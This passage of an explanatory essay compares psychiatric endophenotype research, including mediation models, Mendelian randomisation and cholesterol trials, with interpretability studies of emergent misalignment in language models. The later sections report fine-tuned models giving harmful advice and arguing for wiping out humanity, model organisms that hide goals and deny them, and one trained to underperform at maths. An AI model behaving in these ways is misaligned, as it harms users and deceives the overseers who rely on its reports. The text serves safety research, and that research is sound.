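Suppose larger studies did find that many schizophrenia variants also weaken P50 gating. Weak gating might let in too much sound and sensation, which might eventually bring on psychosis. Or the same variants might weaken gating and separately disturb some other process that brings on psychosis.

### Two models

Kendler and Neale (2010), in *Endophenotype*, drew these possibilities as path diagrams, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

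- Liability-index model: trait ← genes → disorder
- Mediational model: genes → trait → disorder

In the liability-index model, the genes affect the trait and the disorder separately. In the mediational model, they raise the risk of the disorder only by changing the trait.

Both models predict that the trait will run in families with the illness and be more common in healthy relatives than in the general public, as the family criteria for an endophenotype require. They also predict that healthy people with poor scores are more likely to fall ill later. The studies Iacono cites, in which laboratory measures predicted psychiatric problems years ahead, therefore don't favour either model.

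If a drug or a training programme improves the trait, the mediational model predicts less illness, whereas the liability-index model predicts no change. The alpha-7 drug trials attempted such an experiment, but most didn't check whether gating had improved.

Studies of identical twins can test the mediational model without a drug. If one twin scores worse on the trait, the difference comes from environment, chance or measurement error. Under the mediational model, the twin whose trait is truly worse should have a higher risk of illness. If the trait is only an index of genetic liability, both twins should have the same risk. The test isn't decisive, because a head injury to one twin, for example, could affect both the trait and the risk. Kendler and Neale also warn that such studies need very large samples when the disorder is rare or the trait is expensive to measure.

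Kendler and Neale report that Walters and Owen (2007), in *Endophenotypes in psychiatric genetics*, wanted to reserve the word "endophenotype" for traits that fit the mediational model and call the others something like "biomarkers". Very few traits would have qualified, because researchers had rarely shown that a trait was a cause of illness. The term has since become broader. Iacono defines endophenotypes as traits that "index genetic susceptibility", and Liu and Gershon (2024), in *Endophenotype 2.0*, propose including genetically influenced traits linked to treatment as well as to disease.

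### Mixed cases

Few traits are likely to fit either model exactly. In partial mediation, some of the genetic risk passes through the trait and the rest bypasses it. The total genetic effect on the disorder is aβ + c, where a is the effect of the genes on the trait, β is the effect of the trait on the disorder, and c is the direct effect of the genes on the disorder, all in standard deviations.

If no genetic effect bypasses the trait, c is zero and the total is aβ. Since β can't be more than 1 in this model, the disorder can't be more heritable than the trait. Twin studies estimate the heritability of schizophrenia at about 80 per cent, compared with 65 per cent at most for the P300 and 40 to 60 per cent for pursuit gain. Unless measurement error explains the gap, neither trait can be the only route from genes to schizophrenia.

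Causation can also run in the other direction. Poor attention might contribute to schizophrenia, but psychosis also makes it hard to concentrate, especially during an acute episode. Testing healthy relatives guards against this problem, but not against a less direct path that *The P-factor and its genomic and neural equivalents* describes. Variants linked to depression are also linked to poor sleep, low income and traumatic experiences, some of which affect the brain. A brain difference that accompanies genetic risk might therefore result partly from a person's circumstances and experiences.

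The most general model allows some genes to affect only the trait, some only the disorder and some both. The genetic correlation summarises the overlap. Kendler and Neale imagine a biological pathway that splits after four shared steps, A to D. Steps E and F then lead to the trait, and steps G and H lead to the disorder. Variants that affect the shared steps influence both, so the genetic correlation could be high. But a drug that acts on step F would change the trait without affecting the disorder.

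### How measurement error hides a cause

Unreliable measurement can make a cause look like a mere index. Suppose the mediational model is true, with a = 0.6 and β = 0.7. The true genetic effects are then 0.6 on the trait and 0.42 on the disorder. But researchers see only test scores and diagnoses, and each has an accuracy λ, the correlation between the measurement and the true value. This is the square root of the measure's reliability. The observed effects are:

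genetic effect on the measured trait = aλ(trait)

genetic effect on the diagnosis = aβλ(disorder)

Both contain a, so it cancels when we compare them. The trait shows the larger genetic effect only if:

λ(trait) > βλ(disorder)

(The author manuscript of Kendler and Neale's paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

Laboratory measures aren't always more reliable than diagnoses. Kendler and Neale cite reliabilities below 0.30 for some functional MRI tasks, while diagnoses in an Irish family study that combined interviews with hospital records had a reliability of 0.94. Accuracy is the square root of reliability, so reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.94 give accuracies of 0.55 and 0.97. If the true genetic effect on the trait is 0.6 and the trait's effect on the disorder is 0.7, the observed genetic effect is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 on the trait and 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.41 on the diagnosis. Because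 the effect looks weaker on the trait than on the diagnosis, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the trait can't lie on the causal path.

In this example, the trait needs a reliability of at least 0.46 to show the larger effect. Structural MRI easily meets this threshold, with reliabilities above 0.95 for cortical thickness. The Continuous Performance Test, one of the COGS measures, also meets it, with scores that correlated at 0.65 in patients tested a year apart.

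### Neuroticism and depression

Kendler and colleagues tested the two models on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire rather than a laboratory test, but it is heritable and has been proposed as an endophenotype for depression.

Kendler, Neale and Kessler (1993) gave personality questionnaires to 1,733 women from twin pairs in Virginia. Interviewers asked about depression 15 months later, and the women answered the questions again. Neuroticism predicted depression even among women who had reported no earlier episodes. But depression also raised neuroticism, substantially during an episode and moderately afterwards.

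In the best-fitting model, genes that influence both traits explained about 70 per cent of the correlation between neuroticism and liability to depression. Shared environmental causes explained about 20 per cent and the effect of depression on neuroticism about 10 per cent, leaving almost nothing to be explained by an effect of neuroticism on depression. About 45 per cent of the genetic liability to depression was not shared with neuroticism, so genes could not influence depression through neuroticism alone.

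This is good evidence against complete mediation but doesn't exclude a smaller causal role. In another model, Kendler, Kessler and Neale (1993) estimated that 40 per cent of the genetic effect on depression was indirect, passing largely through earlier episodes, stressful events, traumas and neuroticism. A later study of Swedish twins, described in VCU's *Association Between Neuroticism and Risk for Depression May Be Genetic* (2006), supported the liability-index model. The twins had answered a personality questionnaire in the early 1970s, more than 25 years before interviewers asked them about depression. Kendler concluded that neuroticism predicts depression largely because it is "an index of the genetic liability to depression".

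### Testing mediation with polygenic scores

Researchers now often test mediation with polygenic scores. They measure how much of the association between the score and the disorder disappears when they adjust for the trait, and call that share mediated. In *Genetic risk of major depressive disorder*, neuroticism mediated 57 per cent of the association between a polygenic score and clinical depression.

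Such a figure reveals little about causation. If a trait is the only route from genes to the disorder, but its reliability is 0.30, adjusting for it removes only about 30 per cent of the association. Now suppose the trait causes nothing, but all the genes behind it also raise the risk of the disorder. Adjusting for the trait then removes a share roughly equal to its measured heritability, because the trait reveals part of the inherited risk. A mere index with a heritability of 40 per cent would therefore look more like a cause than an unreliably measured real cause does. (Both calculations assume that the polygenic score captures a small, representative part of the genetic risk.)

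Research on ADHD faces the same difficulty. Pinto, Asherson and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Testing for the mediating role of endophenotypes using molecular genetic data* that family and twin studies had identified traits that capture genetic risk for ADHD, but not whether those traits lie on the causal pathway. Polygenic studies have since given mixed answers. *Working memory and reaction time variability mediate the relationship between polygenic risk* cites two of them. In the first, working memory and focused attention fully mediated the link between polygenic risk and hyperactivity, but oddly, the attention measures did not mediate the link with inattention. In the second, working memory and arousal mediated only part of the link with ADHD.

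### Mendelian randomisation and cholesterol

Mendelian randomisation tests whether genetic variants that influence the trait also affect the disorder. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so people with and without a variant are a little like the two groups in a drug trial. Illness later in life can't change which variant a person inherited, which removes one source of reverse causation.

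The comparison is valid only if the variant influences the trait, has no association with anything else that affects both the trait and the disease, and affects the disease only through the trait. A variant that affects two traits shows pleiotropy. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* calls pleiotropy vertical when one trait causes the other, as in the mediational model, and horizontal when the variant affects each trait separately, as in the liability-index model. Mendelian randomisation requires vertical pleiotropy.

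Cholesterol is the standard example. LDL and HDL are two kinds of particle that carry it in the blood. People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) tested whether either association is causal.

A variant near the gene SORT1 raises LDL cholesterol by 0.20 mmol/L and the risk of a heart attack by 16 per cent. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.1 for each extra mmol/L (ln 1.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.74, and e^0.74 ≈ 2.1). The same calculation gives 1.9 for a variant in HMGCR, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, and 2.5 for one in LDLR. Eight of the ten LDL variants gave ratios between 1.4 and 2.5. This agreement is good evidence that LDL causes the extra risk, because these genes do different things and are unlikely all to have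 other effects on the heart in proportion to their effects on LDL.

Variants that raised HDL did not give such consistent results. Six of the 15 were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also affected LDL or triglycerides, another blood fat. Voight and colleagues therefore used variants that appeared to affect HDL alone. The table compares their results with the odds ratios that observational studies would predict. The last row comes from a Danish study described in *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*.

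| Inherited difference | Expected if the association is causal | Found (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LDL higher by 1 standard deviation (13 variants) | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |
| HDL higher by 1 standard deviation (14 variants) | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| HDL higher by 0.29 standard deviations (one variant in LIPG) | 0.87 | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) |
| HDL lower by 17 mg/dL (rare mutations in ABCA1) | 1.70, a hazard ratio | 0.93 (0.53 to 1.62) |

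Inherited differences in LDL cholesterol have a larger effect than the observational studies suggest, probably because the variants act throughout life. Three different sets of HDL variants show no detectable effect. Each confidence interval only just excludes the large benefit that the observational studies implied, so HDL cholesterol could still protect slightly.

The drug trials are mostly consistent with this. *CANHEART* reports that several large trials of HDL-raising drugs failed, including trials of extended-release niacin and of drugs that block the protein CETP. Buzby (2025) writes in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* that doctors are now interested in CETP inhibitors for lowering LDL instead. Ray, who has led several lipid trials, says in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*,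 that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease.

Some researchers still argue that HDL protects the heart. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* calls the genetic evidence inconsistent, partly because variants that reduce CETP activity raise HDL and lower the risk of heart disease. But Voight's group points out that a CETP variant also lowers LDL. Genetic studies reviewed in *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* suggest that smaller HDL particles, but not larger ones, are protective. If so, total HDL cholesterol is a poor measure of the protective particles.

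### When lowering a likely cause doesn't help

Genetic studies have long supported lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle similar to LDL, as a cause of heart disease. Of the ten LDL variants in Voight's study, the one that also raises Lp(a) had the largest effect, increasing the risk of a heart attack by 72 per cent. Yet pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), failed in a trial reported on 7 November 2026. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug reduced Lp(a) by an average of 78 per cent in more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease, but didn't prevent heart attacks, strokes or the trial's other outcomes. CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) reports essentially no difference however the researchers divided the data.

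Ray told Campbell that the result hadn't changed his view of Lp(a) as a cause. He suggested that treatment might have to start earlier, last longer or focus on patients with even higher levels. This is plausible, because genetic studies compare people whose levels have differed since conception, whereas the trial treated people who were already ill. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that changing a causal trait will always help, since the damage may already be done. This also matters for schizophrenia, which probably begins during brain development, years before the first episode of psychosis.

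### Psychiatric uses

Psychiatric traits rarely meet the conditions for Mendelian randomisation as well as LDL does. *Associations of schizophrenia with arrhythmic disorders and electrocardiogram traits*, a 2024 study of whether schizophrenia and heart-rhythm problems cause each other, states that complex traits are unlikely to meet all of them and therefore compares its main estimate with five alternatives. One of these, the weighted median, gives the right answer even if some variants affect the outcome by other routes, as long as those variants carry less than half the weight.

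But such checks can fail when most of the variants act through a common factor. Suppose hundreds of variants increase a general sensitivity to distress, which raises the risk of both chronic pain and depression. Variants with larger effects on pain will then have larger effects on depression, just as they would if pain caused depression.

A 2026 study, *The genetics of fibromyalgia and its relationships to psychiatric and medical traits*, reports that fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread pain, affected 20 of 25 traits and that 22 of them affected fibromyalgia. Only two traits showed no effect in either direction, so 19 appeared to be both causes and effects of fibromyalgia. Some of these two-way effects may be real, but shared genetic liability is a simpler explanation for so many.

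It can also be unclear what a variant represents. *Exploring pleiotropy in Mendelian randomisation analyses* asks what variants associated with starting to smoke capture. They might influence impulsiveness, for example, which could affect mental health independently of smoking. The nicotinic receptor variant that Munafò and Flint describe is easier to interpret because it affects a receptor for nicotine. For ADHD, *ADHD and Student Grades in Children from the ABCD Study®* warns that researchers know little about how the variants act, and that each has such a weak effect that the estimates are prone to bias.

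The comparison with a randomised trial also has limits, because inheritance is random within a family but most studies compare unrelated people, whose variants may differ along with their ancestry and social background. *Use of Mendelian Randomization to assess the causal status of modifiable exposures* notes that the resulting bias is generally worse for behavioural traits, such as depressive symptoms, than for molecules such as blood fats. Comparing siblings avoids much of this bias. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture*, a 2026 study of mood and cognition, used sibling data where available and a method designed to detect variants that act through a common factor.

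*Neuroticism and posttraumatic stress disorder* reports that panic disorder accounts for 3.76 per cent of the effect of one component of neuroticism on post-traumatic stress disorder. Giving two decimal places can mislead, because the data can't justify that precision when the direction of causation is in doubt.

Researchers can't yet use the method for most laboratory endophenotypes because they have no verified variants for those traits, although they already have enough data on schizophrenia. Suppose a variant explains 0.2 per cent of the variance in the P300, and a change of one standard deviation in the P300 changes liability to schizophrenia by 0.3. The variant would explain 0.018 per cent of the variance in liability (0.2 × 0.3²), and testing it would take about 44,000 people, fewer than existing schizophrenia studies include. But even if researchers found such a variant, it couldn't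 show on its own whether it changed liability through the P300 or through some other effect.

For brain structure, researchers have verified enough genetic variants to test whether it causes illness. All ten of Voight's LDL-raising variants were associated with a higher risk of heart attack, nine of them significantly. If a smaller cortical surface area were a major cause of schizophrenia, variants that reduce it should likewise tend to raise the risk of schizophrenia. Zhang and colleagues found no such tendency, so total surface area is unlikely to be a major cause.

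## Whether an internal direction is simpler than emergent misalignment

Endophenotype researchers wanted something measurable inside the brain that would be simpler than a psychiatric diagnosis. Some AI researchers hope to find something similar in language models. They look for patterns in a model's internal numbers that accompany harmful behaviour, and early results suggested that a single pattern might control much of it. Unlike psychiatrists, who can't set a patient's P50 ratio to a chosen value, these researchers can change any number inside an openly available model and see how its answers change.

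### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several of these studies, has 48 layers, each of which produces 5,120 activations per token. Activations depend on both the text and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they are more like a brain recording than DNA.

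A direction is a list of numbers, one for each of the 5,120 activations, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives one score. B-SNIP's composites were weighted sums of the same kind.

Researchers often find a direction by subtracting averages. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 questions, each with one misaligned (harmful) answer and one aligned (acceptable) answer. For each layer they calculated:

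v = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, mᵢ is the list of activations averaged over the misaligned answer to question i, and aᵢ is the same for the aligned answer. Dividing v by its length gives the direction. It contains anything that differs consistently between the two sets of answers, including their style, so at this stage it is only a correlate of misalignment. Two kinds of experiment test whether it also affects behaviour:

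- Ablation removes the direction, so that the score becomes zero: new activations = old activations − (score × direction).
- Steering pushes the model along the direction, or away from it if the strength is negative: new activations = old activations + (strength × direction).

### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, which included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for wiping out humanity. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when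 they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

As with eye tracking, the measured rate depends on the test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley's figures as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Another AI model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

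Other groups soon produced the effect in smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

### Evidence that one direction controls the behaviour

In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen2.5 model on different sets of bad advice and calculated a difference-of-means direction for each resulting model. They compared the directions using cosines, which work much like genetic correlations, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Nadaf reports that the cosines were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random lists of 5,120 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size (1 ÷ √5,120).

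Ablating one of these directions at every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Ablating the same direction removed 90 and 78 per cent of the misalignment in two models with different training data. These reductions are larger than one would expect from the cosines alone. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, ablating one leaves 60 per cent of the other's length (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). The part they share must therefore account for most of the misalignment.

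Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to represent activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which here held 2.1 million directions. Each direction, called a feature, tends to be active in texts that have something in common.

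Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields and on insecure code. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The top feature is usually active in toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. The team suggests that models learn many such characters from the text they first train on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

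The feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although nine of the misaligned models had been used to select it. More usefully, its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

These results make a direction look simpler than the behaviour, but that could mean three different things:

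- Control: changing one direction is enough to change the behaviour.
- Few causes: only a few influences determine how far training moves a model along the direction.
- Generality: the same direction works across different models and kinds of training.

Gottesman and Gould hoped that endophenotypes would have fewer genetic causes than the disorders themselves. Ablation and steering test whether changing an internal direction changes a model's misalignment, which doesn't show how many causes the direction has. A highly polygenic trait can still be easy to control, as statins show for cholesterol. Soligo's group also tested whether a direction generalizes by moving it from one fine-tuned model to another, but all their models were fine-tuned from the same original model on bad advice.

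### Shared components in related models

Two models could have similar directions and still produce misalignment in different ways. In October 2026 Haseeb and Tahir tested whether three fine-tuned versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B shared a circuit, the set of components that produces a behaviour. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

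Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads, and three were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001 (5³ ÷ 368²). Some agreement is unsurprising, since the three models began with identical weights. To test whether the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those the heads would have had in the original model. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers.

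| Fine-tuned on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing five heads removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only about two-fifths in the medical one. The rest must come through other components. The selected heads may also just pass on changes that arise earlier in the model. The rates are imprecise because each comes from 144 answers to only nine questions.

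The three shared heads were partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, this restored 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The medical model wrote all the answers in this test, which may have favoured it.

### Directions that don't transfer

The directions agree less when the training data differ more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model. The medical direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with the financial one, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Part of this gap comes from format. When they trained a Qwen model on the medical advice rewritten as code, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice. They also report that changing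 a dataset's format but not its content cut misalignment by about half on average.

The difference was even clearer with ablation. Removing the medical Olmo model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. The insecure-code direction is almost unrelated to the medical one, so one would expect removing it to have little effect. A comparison with random directions would help show whether the increase is specific to insecure code. Either way, we can't assume that removing a direction will reduce misalignment in one model because it did in another, even when both started from the same weights.

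This is consistent with Soligo's results, because the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new kinds of task.

Different model families are harder to compare because their activations don't correspond. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from four families on insecure code and used regression to translate directions from one family to another. Within a family, subtracting the model's own direction reduced the unwanted behaviour, and in three of the four families random directions had much less effect. Translated directions worked in six of twelve pairings, but random directions did about as well there.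 The unwanted behaviour was code appearing in answers to questions that weren't about code, so the study provides little evidence about harmful advice.

The behaviour also varies. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

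Other training can cause harm without any general shift towards misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on acceptable examples of choosing animals by sex for breeding. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29 to 51 per cent of questions about equality between men and women, up from at most 3.4 per cent before training. Their rate of misaligned answers to the usual emergent misalignment questions stayed below 2 per cent. Bakman and colleagues treat this as a separate phenomenon and call it context confusion. They found a separate direction for each of the three subjects they studied.

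### Several directions in one model

Even a single model may have more than one direction that is enough to produce misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated an analysis like OpenAI's in four open models. They steered with 126 features whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment, and 25 produced it. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misalignment to 62 per cent, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 35 per cent at most. Random features had almost no effect in the three models where the team tried them.

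In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced different kinds of misalignment in response to the same question: dreams of world domination, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. Wang and colleagues had seen similar differences in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

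Long QT syndrome is a rough parallel. A mutation in any of several genes can lengthen the QT interval, so showing that one gene can do this doesn't show which gene is responsible in a particular family. Likewise, steering with a feature can produce misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't produce it through that feature. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the features that produced the most misalignment failed to suppress it across the fine-tuned models.

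Blocking some features may also lead training to use others. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) trained models with a penalty on selected features. This reduced misalignment, but the misalignment returned with longer training. Penalizing more features reduced it further, which suggests that it had come to depend on other directions in the same layer.

Nadaf had more success by removing several directions together, as a subspace. To find it, Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice before any fine-tuning, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define the subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding Nadaf's subspace to the original model raised the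 rate from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a group of directions controls misalignment in one model, but the timing of the removal mattered. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The procedure may therefore have removed the model's ability to imitate any bad character, which is broader than misalignment.

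### Many training examples behind one direction

Control and generality leave open how many causes lie behind a direction. A direction might combine small influences from thousands of training examples, much as one brain measure combines the effects of thousands of variants. As an analogy, one could write:

shift along the direction ≈ influence of example 1 + influence of example 2 + …

A polygenic score has the same form. Data attribution estimates how much each training example influences a model, and researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model without some of those examples.

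Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with Olmo 3 7B and 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using 12 training runs for each test. Training on all the examples gave a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent, and leaving out a random fifth barely changed it. Leaving out the most influential fifth lowered it only to about 40 per cent, so no small group of examples was essential. Leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. The team also ranked the examples by estimated influence and trained models on successive tenths. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range, so the examples did not divide into a few influential ones and many with no effect.

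Although this looks polygenic so far, the examples' influences did not simply add up. If they had, leaving out a random fifth would have reduced the rate to around 36 per cent, and training on a random 5 per cent, about 300 examples, should have produced very little misalignment. Instead, training on that 5 per cent produced slightly more than training on the full dataset. The examples seem to be largely interchangeable, so training on a few hundred can have the same effect as training on all 5,900, whereas a person with 5 per cent of the variants that raise a trait would not have the whole trait.

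Interchangeable examples also make it hard to say what counts as one cause. Variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so geneticists can count them separately. But GPT-4o wrote all the career advice to similar instructions, and thousands of examples may repeat one lesson, such as "give confident, harmful answers", in which case the direction could have a single cause. Paulo and colleagues did find that the more influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities predicted influence only moderately well.

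The most influential examples also differed between models. For career and education advice, some pairs of models ranked the examples in opposite orders, while repeated runs of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. So an example's influence depends on what the model has already learned.

Paulo's group measured harmful answers rather than movement along a direction. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) came closer by estimating how much each example affects a chosen direction, such as one for "evil" behaviour. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the behaviour in every case. But half of each dataset was harmless, so the method could succeed largely by separating harmful examples from harmless ones, and that would show little about how influence is spread among the harmful ones.

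Superficial features of the data can also affect how quickly a model realigns. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment was similarly fast at first, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

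The features themselves exist before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features they had identified. They found stories about villains and domination, as well as sarcastic writing on many subjects. This fits the idea that a feature draws on many scattered sources, but it doesn't show that these documents created it. Fine-tuning on such documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the team reformatted them as answers to questions. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that an AI model wrote from the same material did cause misalignment, at rates of up to about 10 per cent.

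Researchers could better test the polygenic analogy by training models on different numbers of bad examples and measuring both their harmful answers and their movement along a fixed direction. The movement might grow steadily with each example while harmful answers appear only past a certain point, as illness does in Falconer's threshold model. The early rise in the toxic persona feature is a possible sign of this. If the movement instead levelled off after a few hundred examples, as harmful answers did in Paulo's experiments, the remaining thousands would mostly repeat the earlier ones, and comparing the examples to thousands of separate variants would be misleading.

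## How internal markers of AI misalignment fare against the endophenotype criteria

Ablation and steering show whether a direction controls misbehaviour in a model already known to misbehave. Psychiatrists also wanted endophenotypes to reveal risk in people who seemed well. A similar marker would be valuable in AI, because a model could pass every test and still be liable to misbehave later.

Nobody appears to have applied the five endophenotype criteria to AI models. In the nearest comparison, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) applies standards from diagnostic manuals, clinical testing and animal research to 43 studies of machines, 11 of them in AI safety. This table's translation of the criteria is therefore new, and loose in several places.

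| Endophenotype criterion | Test on AI models |
|---|---|
| Association with the illness | The marker goes with misbehaviour |
| Heritability | Training produced the marker, which persists in a new conversation |
| Independence of state | The marker is present while the model behaves well |
| Co-segregation in families | Among versions fine-tuned from one model, those with the marker tend to be those that misbehave |
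| Higher rate in healthy relatives | Versions that had some harmful training but don't misbehave show the marker more than the original model does |

Psychiatrists look for an association between a marker and an illness by comparing people with and without the illness, whereas many AI studies compare different answers from one model. A marker that rises whenever a model lies is more like a sign that a patient is currently hallucinating than a trait of that patient.

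Heritability has no close equivalent in AI models. Training corresponds to genes and upbringing together, and researchers choose which models to make, so there is no natural population in which to measure how much variation is inherited. Researchers can instead compare a trained model with an otherwise identical copy without that training, or check whether a change persists in a new conversation. Schulz and Scheuber call a change "lasting" if it persists and "in-context" if it depends on the text the model has just read.

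Siblings differ in which random half of each parent's variants they inherit, but fine-tuned versions of a model differ in whatever the researcher changed. A marker and misbehaviour could therefore appear together just because both depend on the format of the training data. It is also hard to say which well-behaved versions count as at risk. The best candidates are models trained on too few bad examples to misbehave. If these count, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o meets the fifth criterion, because its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad.

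### Probes for deception

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, here deception, from a model's activations. Its accuracy is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For comparison, the P50 deficit of 0.93 standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 0.74 for distinguishing patients with schizophrenia from healthy people.

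Some probes do much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it should have known was false. They tested the probes on eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Each had a hidden goal, such as inventing citations when asked about AI safety, and denied having it. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths.

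In one comparison, two model organisms both denied having a particular goal, and only one was lying. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones, although the transcripts had the same structure. This result is good evidence that the probe detects something in the model beyond its visible answer, and it roughly meets the co-segregation criterion.

However, the group kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which left out less clear cases. A simpler measure also did just as well. When the group asked the models whether they had answered truthfully, the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

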